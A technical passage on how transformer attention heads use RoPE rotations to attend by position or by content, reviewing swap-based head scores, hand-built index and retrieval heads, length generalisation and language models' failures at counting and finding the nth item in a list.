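A replaced word can also fail to change a model's answer in a list far too short for dilution to matter, even when the word draws extra attention. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asked small open models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten words. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 10 when all ten were "apple", but still answered 10 when "banana" replaced one of them near the middle. In 10 of the model's 36 layers, the last token gave "banana" two to four times as much attention as an average "apple".

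Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 even when all ten words were "apple". Venkatesh found that a simple linear formula could recover the correct count from the last token's vector in every layer after the embeddings, and that a late feed-forward block changed the leading answer from 12 to 8. Switching that block off never produced the correct answer of 10. In the lists used to fit the formula, the number of repeated words always equaled the list's length, so the formula may have recovered the length rather than the count of "apple".

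## Swapping blocks of text to tell positional heads from symbolic ones

Replacing a word, as in these counting lists, removes old content and adds new content, so it is hard to tell which change moved a head's attention. A swap avoids this problem because it only reorders the existing text. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* (2026), the conference version of their 2025 paper, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues used swaps to formally define positional and symbolic heads and to score every head in a model.

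### Scores that stay and scores that move

Take a head at the last position of a sequence and hold its query fixed. Let s(k, j) be the score that the head would give to token k if that token stood at position j. In the actual sequence every token stands at its own position, so the actual scores are s(1, 1), s(2, 2) and so on. The definitions cover all tokens before the last one:

- The head acts positionally on the sequence if s(k, j) = s(j, j) for every k and j. Putting another token at position j doesn't change the score there.
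- The head acts symbolically on the sequence if s(k, j) = s(k, k) for every k and j. Moving token k to another position doesn't change its score.

These numbers form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each position. A positional head has the same score throughout each column, and a symbolic head has the same score throughout each row. If a head is both, every entry in the grid is the same, so the head gives all the earlier tokens equal weight.

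Real heads rarely fit either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version, which they call the exclusion principle. Let P be the average of (s(k, j) − s(j, j))² over all k and j, which is zero for a positional head. Let S be the average of (s(k, j) − s(k, k))², which is zero for a symbolic one. Then

variance of the actual scores ≤ P + S

The proof compares two actual scores, s(j, j) and s(k, k), through the intermediate score s(k, j). Putting token k at position j changes the score by an amount that counts towards P, and then moving token k to its own position adds a change that counts towards S. The square of the total change is at most twice the sum of the squares of these two changes. The squared difference between two actual scores, averaged over all pairs, is twice their variance, so the factors of two cancel.

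A head that is close to both types therefore has nearly equal scores, but only on average. Suppose a purely symbolic head gives one of 10,000 tokens a score of 10 and all the others 0. S is zero, P is only 0.02 and the variance is 0.01, so by these averages the head is almost positional and almost uniform, even though that one token gets 0.69 of the attention. Most swaps exchange two tokens that both score 0, so they can't show whether the head is positional or symbolic.

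### Scoring a head by hand

To score real heads, Urrutia and colleagues work with attention weights and give more importance to the swaps that involve a lot of attention. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the prompt into blocks, such as lines, and average the last token's attention weights over each block.
2. Swap two blocks and compute the averages again at the same two places. If the blocks differ in length, the boundaries shift to fit.
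3. Compare the two averages before and after by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two pairs of numbers divided by the product of their lengths. The positional score compares the new pair with the old one. The symbolic score compares the new pair with the old one in reverse order.
4. Average each score over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between blocks that received very different amounts of attention.

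Suppose a prompt has two blocks, "Ann red" and "Bob blue", followed by a question, and a head gives the tokens in the first block an average weight of 0.40 and those in the second 0.10. If the head is positional, swapping the blocks doesn't change the average weight at each position, so its positional score is 1. Its symbolic score compares (0.40, 0.10) with (0.10, 0.40), which gives 0.08/0.17, or 0.47.

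| Head | Averages before the swap | Averages after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely positional | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Purely symbolic | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| In between | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The uniform head scores 1 on both, as the exclusion principle suggests. But the last row shows that a head that mixes the two behaviours can also score fairly high on both. Even a head that gives one block twice as much weight as the other can score 0.95 on both.

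The lower score of a pure head mostly reflects how unevenly it divides attention between the two blocks. A purely positional head has a symbolic score of 0.04 if it gives one block 49 times as much weight as the other, but 0.92 if the ratio is only 1.5.

Cosine similarity also ignores the total weight on the two blocks. If a swap cut both averages to a hundredth of their old values because the head now attended to something else, the positional score would still be 1. For a head that attends mainly to text outside the list, both scores depend on the tiny weights it gives the list.

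### Gemma 2 2B and 256 favourite colours

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with 8 heads each. They used the prompts with 256 names and favourite colours described earlier, and treated each line, such as "Alice likes the color Red", as a block. They chose nine evenly spaced lines, swapped them with one another, and asked about each in turn.

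Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and those in late layers tended to be more symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues take the negative correlation between the two scores across the model as strong support for the exclusion principle. However, the scoring method makes some negative correlation likely, because when a head attends unevenly to two blocks, the averages after a swap cannot closely match both the original pair and its reverse.

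Whether a head was positional or symbolic also correlated with the RoPE frequencies it used. Barbero and colleagues had seen this link in particular heads of Gemma 7B, and Urrutia and colleagues looked for it in every head. They scored each of a head's 128 rotating pairs of dimensions as if it were a separate head. Slowly rotating pairs tended to be symbolic and faster ones positional, though some of the fastest scored high on both. The table shows three frequencies from one head in layer 12. The number of turns is calculated assuming six tokens per line, or 1,536 tokens for the whole list.

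| Frequency | Tokens per full turn | Turns over the list | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | about 58,000 | 0.03 | symbolic |
| Intermediate | about 2,500 | 0.6 | positional |
| Fastest | 6.3 | 244 | high on both scores |

The slowest pair hardly rotates across the whole list, so its contribution depends almost entirely on content. The intermediate pair makes less than one full turn, so each part of the list has its own angle. A head can use that angle to favour one region, but not precisely enough to pick out a single token.

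Urrutia and colleagues attribute the fastest pair's two high scores to uniform attention, and their plot of its weights does look flat. However, averaging over each line would produce the same scores even without uniform attention. The fastest pair makes about one full turn per line, so a preference for certain positions within a line would largely cancel out in the line's average. The test therefore can't detect the kind of precision that the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B get from their fastest pairs.

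As a whole, this head in layer 12 also scores fairly high on both measures, but for a different reason. Its key vectors have most of their length in the slow pairs, which makes the head partly symbolic, and some in intermediate pairs, which makes it partly positional. It is a real example of the "in between" row in the earlier table.

The results also depended on which line the question was about. Symbolic behaviour predominated for questions about the first line, but positional behaviour gradually overtook it as the question moved towards line 256. A label such as "positional head" is therefore incomplete without the prompt used to measure the head.

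Urrutia and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen2 (0.5B and 1.5B). In all four, behaviour was mostly symbolic when the question was about the first line. In a later paper, Urrutia and colleagues describe a wider pattern "in many real models", with positional heads in early layers and symbolic heads in deeper ones. They compare the models using plots and give no number for how closely the models agree. All five models use RoPE, have at most about 3 billion parameters, and were tested on the same kind of list.

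### Checking the labels in other ways

A block's average weight can stay the same when the weights inside it change. Suppose a head gives the name in a line a weight of 0.6 and the colour 0.2. After a swap, it gives the new name 0.2 and the new colour 0.6. The average is 0.4 both times, so the head looks positional even though its attention has shifted from the name to the colour. The later paper by Urrutia and colleagues avoids this problem by swapping single tokens and comparing their weights directly. In small models that they trained from scratch, every head started with high scores on both measures and nearly uniform attention. Clearly positional or symbolic heads appeared as the models learned their tasks.

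Another difficulty is that swapping two lines of a prompt and rerunning the model matches the definitions exactly only in the first layer. The definitions hold the query fixed and rearrange the vectors that enter one head, but in later layers the swap may also have changed the query and the other tokens' vectors.

This matters when comparing the scores with a more direct test of what drives the model's answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gave the same version of Gemma 2 2B lists of 20 short statements, such as who loves which food, then took the internal vector at the last token of one prompt and inserted it at the last token of another. The prompts were arranged so that the inserted vector pointed to one entry by its place in the list, to another by the name in the question, and to a third by the answer itself. Near the start and end of the list, the model's answer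 matched the entry indicated by place, but in the middle only about 20% of answers did.

For the first entry, this result may be compatible with the swap scores, although they were mostly symbolic there and so seem to contradict it. In the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, the model uses the name in the question to determine the matching entry's number in the list, say two, and then retrieves the answer by that number. If someone moves the entry to fifth place and runs the model again, the number changes to five and the attention follows the text. The swap test would count a head that does this as symbolic, even though the head uses a position. The lists also had very different lengths, which may explain part of the difference.

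In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) used a stricter definition, counting a head as positional if its average attention pattern over several ordinary texts depended only on the distance between tokens. By this definition, only 10 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B were positional, and they were spread through the middle of the model rather than concentrated in the early layers. A head that always attends to the first token would be positional under Urrutia and colleagues' definition but not under Thornton's, because later tokens are farther from the first token.

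Thornton also tested whether these ten heads need the content of the text. Replacing their attention with fixed patterns based on distance left Gemma's perplexity essentially unchanged, while the same replacement in the ten heads that fitted the pattern worst raised it by 12.8%. This is firmer evidence than labeling the heads as positional, since it shows that the model can do without content-dependent attention in them, at least on the texts tested. But the count of positional heads is less stable near the threshold, and in the smallest GPT-2 it ranged from three to seven of 144 heads, depending on the texts and the length used for the measurement.

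### Tasks that call for one type of head

To find out what each type of head can do, Urrutia and colleagues designed two tasks for a transformer with one layer and one head. In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number, and the model must return the symbol at that position. Positions start at zero, so the answer to "a b c d 2" is "c". In the retrieval task, the input is a list of pairs followed by a symbol, and the model must return the matching pair. The answer to "a3 b5 c1 b" is "b5".

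A purely symbolic head cannot solve the index task. A swap doesn't change its output, so it gives the same answer to "a b c d 2" and "a b d c 2", and one of these answers must be wrong. A purely positional head fails at retrieval because a swap can change its output even though its attention stays on the same positions. If it correctly returned "b5" before the swap, it now returns whichever pair has taken that place.

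The retrieval result assumes that the model outputs the symbol with the most attention. If an arbitrary feed-forward network can process the head's output, it can sometimes undo the limitation, so the type of head alone doesn't determine what a whole model can compute. Urrutia and colleagues give an example with two pairs, in which a positional head always passes on both in fixed proportions and the network picks the one that matches the question.

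A positional head for the index task can be built from a single RoPE frequency. It works like the previous-token head described earlier, except that the query's angle depends on the requested position j. The score at position i is cos(θ(j − i)), where θ is the rotation per token. If θ is π/n for a list of n symbols, the score has a single peak at i = j.

The paper's proof that this head always outputs the correct answer does not account for repeated symbols. For the input "a b b b 0", the four scores are 1, 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The "a" gets more weight than any single "b", but the three together outweigh it by 3.52 to 2.72, so the model outputs "b". Multiplying all the scores by 4 corrects this case, and a multiplier of about 700 is enough for any list of 32 symbols. The multiplier has to be large because neighbouring positions have nearly equal scores, and the gap between them shrinks as the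 list grows.

The retrieval head needs no positional encoding. It gives each symbol its own direction on a circle, and the query points in the direction of the symbol to be matched. Repeated pairs can cause errors in this head in the same way, but with 16 symbols and 32 pairs, a multiplier of about 45 is enough to prevent them.

Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models of this kind on lists of 32 tokens, giving each model a single rotation speed between zero and one full turn over the input. Models with slow rotations could not learn the index task well, and models with fast rotations did badly at retrieval. Because the experimenters set the speed, the results show that speed caused the difference in these small models, whereas in Gemma the link between frequency and head type is only a correlation. The trained index models learned the same arrangement as the hand-built head, with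 keys in one direction and queries fanned out by position. The head in layer 12 of Gemma has a similar arrangement at one of its intermediate frequencies.

Some tasks need both positional and symbolic information. If the model has to return the last pair containing "a" in "a3 b5 a7 a", a symbolic head gives "a3" and "a7" equal scores, while a positional head's scores don't depend on which pairs contain "a". Urrutia and colleagues show that two frequencies are enough for this task. One has zero rotation and matches the symbol, and the other rotates slowly and adds a small bonus for recent positions. The bonus has to be smaller than the score gap between matching and non-matching symbols, or a recent wrong pair could score higher than the right one. In training, models with a single frequency failed at this task, and those with two succeeded as long as the second was not too fast.

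### Why accuracy depends on the place in the list

When the rotation was too slow for the index task, the models' accuracy formed a U-shaped curve across the list, highest near the two ends and lowest in the middle. When the rotation was too fast for retrieval, the curve was inverted, with accuracy highest in the middle.

The U-shape follows from the cosine scores. A target in the middle has close neighbours on both sides that score nearly as high as it does, while a target at an end has them on only one side. With five positions and a rotation of 36 degrees per token, a target gets a weight of 0.36 at either end and 0.27 in the middle.

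For retrieval, Urrutia and colleagues prove the inverted curve in a simplified case with one special token among identical fillers. The rotation now interferes with matching by content, and the head does best by aligning its query for the middle of the list. Towards the ends, the rotation turns the keys away from this alignment until the special token and the fillers score almost the same. With five positions and a rotation of 30 degrees, the special token gets a weight of 0.57 in the middle and 0.48 at either end.

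Urrutia and colleagues compare the U-shaped curve to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information from the middle of a long prompt less well than information near its ends. Their proof covers one head with one frequency, so it can't establish the cause of the effect in a model with hundreds of heads. Patching results from Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the comparison more plausible. In Gemma 2 2B, they found that the positional signal was concentrated on the correct entry near the ends of a list but spread over several neighbouring entries in the middle.

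## Following numbers or letters through longer sequences

The index and retrieval tasks each require a single lookup. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia and colleagues chained up to four lookups, trained a small model on each kind of chain, and tested both models on sequences far longer than those in training.

### Jumping by number and by letter

In the number task, letters come first and numbers follow. Starting at the last token, the model has to jump back by that number of places, and keep jumping until it lands on a letter. Take the sequence

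a b c d 2 4 1 2

The final 2 leads two places back to the 4, and the 4 leads four places back to "b", which is the answer.

In the letter task, every token is a pair, and the second letter of the current pair is the first letter of the pair to find next. Take

a3 b5 c1 eb fc ge

Here "ge" leads to "eb", which leads to "b5". That pair ends in a number, so it is the answer.

Neither path lands on the 1 in the first sequence or on "fc" in the second. Deleting the 1 still changes the answer from "b" to "c" because it changes the distances, but deleting "fc" has no effect.

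For each task, Urrutia and colleagues trained one 12-layer RoPE model with a single head per layer. Every training sequence had 17 tokens: eight possible answers, eight tokens that direct the jumps, and the token to start from.

These models can follow several jumps because each layer updates all positions at once. In the number example, the first layer copies "b" to the position of the 4. In that same layer, the last position attends two places back, to the 4, but the head copies nothing because that position still held a number when the layer began. When the second layer begins, that position holds "b", so the head copies "b" to the last position. Four jumps therefore take four layers with positional heads, and symbolic heads in the remaining layers keep the answer in place.

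The researchers inferred this from attention patterns on correctly solved sequences and did not switch heads off to confirm it, but the training curves are consistent with it. The number model learned one-jump sequences first, then two, three and four, as positional heads (identified by their block-swap scores) appeared in one layer after another. The letter model learned all four types of sequence at about the same time, once the head in its last layer had become symbolic.

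### One rotating pair for each task

Urrutia and colleagues also built a head by hand for each task, using one RoPE pair that turns by θ radians per token.

The number head works like the index head described earlier, with identical keys and a rotated query, except that it counts from the end. For a jump of j places, a token r places back gets a score of cos(θ(r − j)), which is 1 at the target.

Like the earlier retrieval head, the letter head arranges letters on a circle, with neighbouring letters an angle ω apart. A token r places back whose first letter is k steps round the circle from the target letter scores cos(kω + rθ). RoPE's rotation interferes with the matching, so θ should be tiny or zero. With eight letters and no rotation, a matching pair scores 1 and the closest wrong letter scores 0.71, at any distance.

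The trained models used speeds similar to these. In its first four layers, the number model relied on pairs that turn by an average of 0.87 to 1 radian per token. The letter model's average was between 0.0027 and 0.087 radians per token in every layer.

### How the margins shrink

For sequences of n tokens, Urrutia and colleagues give these upper bounds on the margin, which they call the discrepancy:

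number head: margin ≤ min(1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²)

letter head: margin ≤ 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

The number head's first limit is how well it can separate the target from its neighbours. Each neighbour is one rotation step, θ, from the target and scores cos θ, so when the rotation is slow, its score is close to the target's.

A faster rotation runs into the second limit because it eventually brings some distant token almost exactly back into line. If we divide the circle into n equal arcs and mark the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ and so on up to nθ, two marks must share an arc. If those marks are t steps apart, t steps turn the arrow to within 2π/n of a whole number of turns. A token t places from the target then scores at least 1 − 2π²/n².

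The table uses θ = 0.8, so 1 − cos θ is 0.30 and the second limit is the smaller one at all three lengths. The last two columns are for a target near one end of the sequence.

| Tokens | Upper bound on the margin | Actual margin | Distance from target to closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.0068 | 8 |
| 100 | 0.00197 | 0.00016 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000197 | 0.0000061 | 699 |

The proof needs one correction. It assumes that a token t places from the target always exists, but when the target is in the middle, no token is more than about n/2 places away. In that case, the bound should be about four times as large. For example, with ten tokens, a rotation of 60 degrees and a target five places back, the margin is 0.5. The rate of 1/n² still holds.

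Multiplying all the scores by a constant widens the margin. A single-pair head, whatever its angle, needs a multiplier of at least 11 to put 0.9 of its weight on a target at one end of 10 tokens, and at least 1,100 for 100 tokens. The largest spread of scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B, 32.74, corresponds to a multiplier of about 16, which would be enough for only about a dozen tokens.

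Real heads can combine many pairs, and then the bound no longer applies. In the table, the closest rival at 100 tokens is 55 places from the target. If the head also uses a second pair that turns by 0.1 radian per token, and weights both pairs equally, that rival's score falls from 0.9998 to 0.85 of the maximum. The next rival to score close to the maximum is 63 places away, where both pairs have almost completed a whole number of turns. More pairs at different speeds make such coincidences rarer. The theorem therefore describes two particular constructions and doesn't prove that every positional head loses its margin this quickly.

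For the letter head, with eight letters and a rotation of 0.0027, the bound is 0.27 at 10 tokens and 0.13 at 100. It reaches zero at about 290 tokens because the rotation over that distance equals the angle between two letters, so a wrong letter far back can score as high as the right letter close by. With no rotation, the margin stays at 0.29 for any length, although dispersion still affects the head.

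### Longer inputs for the trained models

Urrutia and colleagues tested the trained models on longer inputs by adding irrelevant tokens at the front, which left the path to the answer and the length of every jump unchanged. The letter model's accuracy remained above 90% up to a length of 850, which is 53 times the 16 tokens that preceded the starting token in training. The number model barely generalised.

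The number model did not have to count any further than before, so the added tokens must have caused its errors. The theory offers a possible explanation. At a rotation of 0.866 radians per token, the average in three of the model's early layers, the highest-scoring token other than the target within the training length is 7 places from the target and gets 0.976 of the top score. In a longer sequence, a token 29 places from the target gets 0.9998. Training did not penalize attention to that token, because no training sequence was long enough to contain it.

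The letter model's success fits the theory less closely. At the average speed of its third layer, the construction would lose its margin at about 290 tokens, but the model was still accurate at 850. It probably relied partly on slower pairs. The slowest available pair would keep the margin until about 6,800 tokens.

The experiment used only one trained model per task, so it can't show how much results vary between training runs. Training at a single fixed length may also have made the number model unusually brittle.

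### Number and letter lookups in large language models

Urrutia and colleagues then gave one-jump versions of both tasks to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They turned reasoning off and asked for only the answer. Each cell shows accuracy on numbers, then on letters.

| Length | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
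| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

At length 32, all three models scored below 0.5 on numbers and at least 0.88 on letters. At length 100, they scored below 0.1 on numbers and at least 0.66 on letters. A random guess among 26 letters would be right about 4% of the time, so at length 100 the models did little better on numbers than guessing. Letter matching also got worse at greater lengths, especially in the two GPT models.

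The choice of models favours the letter task somewhat. Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on letters at length 16, but set no minimum score for numbers. The letter requirement ruled out Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They also dropped Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which wrote out their reasoning on long sequences despite the instructions.

### Counting as a rival explanation

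Unlike the test of the small models, this one changes two things at once. A longer list has more tokens competing for attention, and its answer can be further back. A model that can't count back 60 places would fail such questions even if its attention were perfectly sharp. Two of the three models already had trouble with 12 tokens, where dispersion should matter little.

The published accuracies allow a rough check of whether accuracy depends only on how far back the answer is. If it does, and the requested positions were spread evenly over the list, then accuracy times length, which is roughly the number of positions a model can reach, should never fall as the list grows. This number is about 5 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 at every length from 12 to 48, and between 7 and 10 for GPT-5.5, so a limit on counting could explain both results. For GPT-5.4, it falls from about 17 at length 24 to only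 8 at length 48. The longer list seems to have made even nearby positions harder for GPT-5.4 to find, so distance alone does not explain its errors.

Other work confirms that counting is fragile for reasons unrelated to long contexts. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Qwen 2.5 32B was always right on lists of ten common words but right only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, where it often answered with a nearby even number. Other models made different kinds of errors on identical prompts. All seven did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings used about four times as many tokens, which is the opposite of what dilution alone would predict. When a model was wrong, a simple linear formula could usually recover the true count from its internal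 vector.

Zhang and Xiong found that models with 4 billion or more parameters counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly but often failed to retrieve an item by its position from the end, so knowing a list's length is not enough to find a place in it. Their counting results differ from those of Ait Hou and colleagues, perhaps because the models are newer or because each prompt included three worked examples.

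The language-model results show that lookup by number fails much earlier than lookup by letter, but they don't show whether the cause is poor counting or a shrinking margin. A cleaner test would have large models count back between one and ten places while the list grows at the front, as in the small-model experiment.

### What carries over to longer sequences

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) found a better result for attention to position. They trained a single RoPE head on sequences of 8 to 16 random tokens to copy the token one, two or three places before the last token. At length 48, the head's accuracy was 0.83 for a distance of one and stayed at 1.00 for a distance of two. With learned absolute position vectors, accuracy fell to about 0.07 once sequences were longer than those in training, compared with 0.05 for guessing.

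The absolute vectors fail because training never adjusts the ones beyond position 16. RoPE has no such untrained part because "two places back" means the same in a sequence of 48 tokens as in one of 16. In every run and at every length, the RoPE head's average attention was highest at the correct distance.

Singh and colleagues found that the head does this using a direction shared by the keys of different tokens. The average query is roughly that direction rotated back by the required distance, as in the hand-built number head. For distances of two and three, the shared direction accounted for about 80% of the keys' squared length. The rest depends on the token, so replacing a token can still change the score at its position.

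Unlike the hand-built head, the trained head has 32 rotating pairs. When all the pairs have equal weight, a token next to the target gets 0.96 to 0.97 of the top score, while the best token at least four places away gets only 0.67 to 0.79. The tokens that score closest to the target are therefore its immediate neighbours, which are present at every length. Adding more tokens did not produce the ever-smaller score gaps that the 1/n² bound describes.

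Attention to the target still fell with length, from 0.83 at length 12 to 0.69 at length 48 for a distance of two. Singh and colleagues fitted the formula 1/(1.06 + 0.0067(L − 1)) to this decline, where L is the length. If the formula held well beyond their tests, the target's weight would be about 0.13 at 1,000 tokens and 0.015 at 10,000. When the same total width was divided among four heads, the weight at length 48 was only 0.30, because each head had fewer pairs and so a less sharply peaked score.

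The task is also easier than the number task, because the distance never changes. In a variant where the last token selects a distance of one or three, a single head was perfectly accurate at training lengths, but Singh and colleagues did not report its accuracy on longer sequences. The difference from the number model could therefore come from the variable jumps, the several layers or the fixed training length, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

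### Stable preferences against precise positions

Pretrained language models use RoPE both to match content and to find positions, and the two uses can conflict. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) proved in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that if one key scores higher than another at one position, the chance that it scores lower at a different position approaches one half as the context grows. So does the chance that RoPE fails to favour a nearer position over a much farther one.

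Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, extended this work to queries and keys whose strength varies between pairs, as it does in trained models. They study two failures:

- Semantic reversal: a query prefers one key to another, but moving both to a different distance reverses the preference.
- Positional insensitivity: moving a key by one place hardly changes its score, so the head can't tell neighbouring positions apart.

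The more consistently a query prefers one token across distances, the less its scores tend to change when a token moves. Suppose that at distance m, a query's score for "red" exceeds its score for "green" by 1 + 2cos(m), where the 1 comes from slow pairs and the cosine from a fast pair. The query then prefers "green" at about a third of all distances. Shrinking the cosine term to 0.5cos(m) makes the query prefer "red" at every distance, but changing the distance by one then changes the difference in scores by at most 0.48, compared with 1.9 before.

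Longer contexts make the compromise harder, because more of the pairs turn repeatedly. With Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest covers about a hundredth of a turn. Wu and colleagues' theorem states that, under certain conditions, any fixed comparison between two keys has a maximum context length. Beyond that length, either reversals become more frequent than a chosen tolerance or the comparison hardly responds to one-place shifts. The theorem covers only one comparison in one head, so a model could still use some heads for content and others for position.

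To see which failure matters in practice, Wu and colleagues recorded queries and keys from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 long-context task settings and calculated how the scores would change with distance. Reasoning tasks were relatively prone to semantic reversal, and retrieval tasks with many competing keys to positional insensitivity. These rankings compare the 49 settings and don't show how often either failure caused a wrong answer. Three tasks about adjacent items ranked among the most prone to reversal in Qwen but between 34th and 38th in Llama.

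They then strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads, without retraining. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in Llama. However, for each figure they chose the best of several strengths using the same examples on which they measured accuracy, so some of the gain could be luck. Even with this selection, more than a third of the settings did not improve.

The results of Singh and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues are less contradictory than they look, because they concern different tasks. Singh and colleagues study a head trained to find one distance. Its pairs all line up only at the target, so a distant token's position alone does not give it a higher score than the target. Wu and colleagues study comparisons between tokens, where the pairs need not line up at the relevant distance. Both agree that the same RoPE rule can work less well at greater lengths,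 but Singh and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution in the softmax, while Wu and colleagues find that the scores are already unreliable before the softmax.

### Whether relative position escapes the limit

RoPE does not fail abruptly the way learned absolute position vectors do, but its attention scores stay bounded, so it is still subject to dispersion and to the continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues.

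However, a limit that applies to every fixed model may not matter at a given length. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, analysed the same single-pair head with rounded arithmetic. They define its certified range as the greatest length at which the target's score exceeds every other token's by enough that the other tokens' weights round to zero. For any finite length, some combination of angle, score multiplier and precision has a certified range that long, but the 1/n² bound keeps the range of any fixed combination finite.

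The angle must not be a rational fraction of a full turn. Urrutia and colleagues require only that the angle be irrational, which isn't enough. For example, 2π/7 is irrational, but a rotation of 2π/7 per token repeats every seven tokens.

Jerad and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. One task was to tell whether the last symbol was an "a", which requires looking one place back from the end marker. With RoPE's usual settings, the models were perfect only up to an average length of 45.5. The measure is strict, since a single error at any length ends the count, but the result suggests that even the simplest relative lookup can start to fail just past the training length. Six of the seven speed settings they tried still did better than NoPE on this task.

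When the task was to check the first symbol instead, NoPE models were perfect up to an average length of 470.5, while the averages for RoPE models ranged from 146.9 to 402.9. Jerad and colleagues suggest leaving some dimensions unrotated, so that a model can use rotation for nearby positions without disturbing its access to distant tokens.

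## Asking language models for the nth item in a list

The tests of number lookup in large models did not separate poor counting from dispersion. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang and Xiong largely rule out dispersion by using lists of only 5, 10 or 20 items. The models still did much worse counting from the end of a list than from the start.

### Eight kinds of question

Each question gives a position and asks for the item there, or gives an item and asks for its position. The count runs forward or backward, starting from one end of the list or from another item. For the list "K T B M R", the possibilities are:

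| Where the count starts | Find the item | Find the position |
|---|---|---|
| The start | What is the 2nd letter? (T) | What number is T? (2) |
| The end | What is the 2nd letter from the end? (M) | What number is M from the end? (2) |
| Another item, going forward | Which letter is 2 places after T? (M) | How many places after T is M? (2) |
| Another item, going backward | Which letter is 2 places before M? (T) | How many places before M is T? (2) |

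Some lists contained single letters and others contained words of several tokens. Zhang and Xiong drew 50 random lists for each setting and put three worked examples before every question, so errors are unlikely to come from confusion about the format, such as whether to count from 0 or 1. The models had to answer immediately, except in a separate test of reasoning.

### Forward and backward accuracy

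Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, found the nth letter from the start of a 20-letter list in 83.9% of trials but the nth from the end in only 16.1%. That is close to the 15% a model would score by getting three of the 20 places right and missing the rest. The 2B model scored 22.9% from the start and 5.8% from the end, compared with 5% for guessing. Both models did better when asked how many items a list contained. The 9B model made no errors, and the 2B model was right 78% of the time.

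The 4B model's wrong answers to forward questions were scattered around the right position. For backward questions, the model kept returning the same few answers regardless of the position asked about.

Larger models come close to perfect accuracy when counting from the start of a list. Counting backward from the end remains harder across the model families that Zhang and Xiong tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

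In the paper's most striking example, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time when asked for the second-to-last letter in the list "X, V, Z, Y". It also usually failed to repeat the second-to-last branch of a short Python "if" statement. The paper's abstract describes this as a two-line snippet, but the prompt has four lines that form two branches. Some of these failures may therefore come from uncertainty about what counts as a branch, so the letter test is better evidence.

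### Why dispersion is not the main cause

Forward and backward questions use lists of the same length, so attention being spread over more tokens can't explain why one model scores 83.9% on one type of question and 16.1% on the other.

The prompts are also short, since a question about 20 letters takes only a few hundred tokens even with three worked examples. By the earlier formula, if all the other tokens tie, a target needs a margin of 7.9 to hold 0.9 of a head's attention among 300 tokens, and 14.8 among 300,000. Models that can find one fact among 300,000 tokens should easily keep their attention on one letter among 20. Dispersion may contribute to the decline with length in the number-jumping task, but the nth-item errors appear in prompts so short that dispersion should not matter.

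Slow rotation made neighbouring positions hard to tell apart in the index task. It might also explain the 4B model's errors on forward questions, which were often near the right answer. It doesn't explain why the model gave the same few answers to different backward questions.

### A running count from the start

Zhang and Xiong speculate that, as a model reads a list, it may tag each item with its number from the start. The last item's tag would then give the length of the list, and to answer a forward question, the model would only need to find the item with the right tag. They cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a similar running count of characters.

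A model can't tag items from the end in the same way. In "K T B M R", the causal mask keeps information about R out of M's vector, so that vector can't record that only one letter follows. To find the second letter from the end, the model would have to take the length, 5, calculate 5 − 2 + 1 = 4, and look up the letter tagged 4.

Qwen3.5-9B counts the items perfectly and finds forward positions 84% of the time, so it can do at least two of these steps separately. If it could also subtract correctly and combine the steps, it should score roughly 84% on backward questions. It scores 16%, which suggests that, if the conjecture is right, the model has trouble subtracting or carrying out all the steps in a single pass through its layers.

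Zhang and Xiong also blame RoPE, because it never adds a position to a token's own vector. This explanation is less convincing, because their proposed tags would already be in those vectors, and Haviv and colleagues could read positions from the vectors of a model with no positional encoding.

A model could also find an item near the end without subtraction. In the four-letter prompt, the question came before the list, so the second-to-last letter was always the same distance from the end of the prompt. Singh and colleagues showed that a single RoPE head can learn to find a token at a fixed distance. Claude's error is therefore probably a gap in what the model learned rather than a limit of the architecture. Looking a fixed distance back would fail for words of several tokens, because the distance varies.

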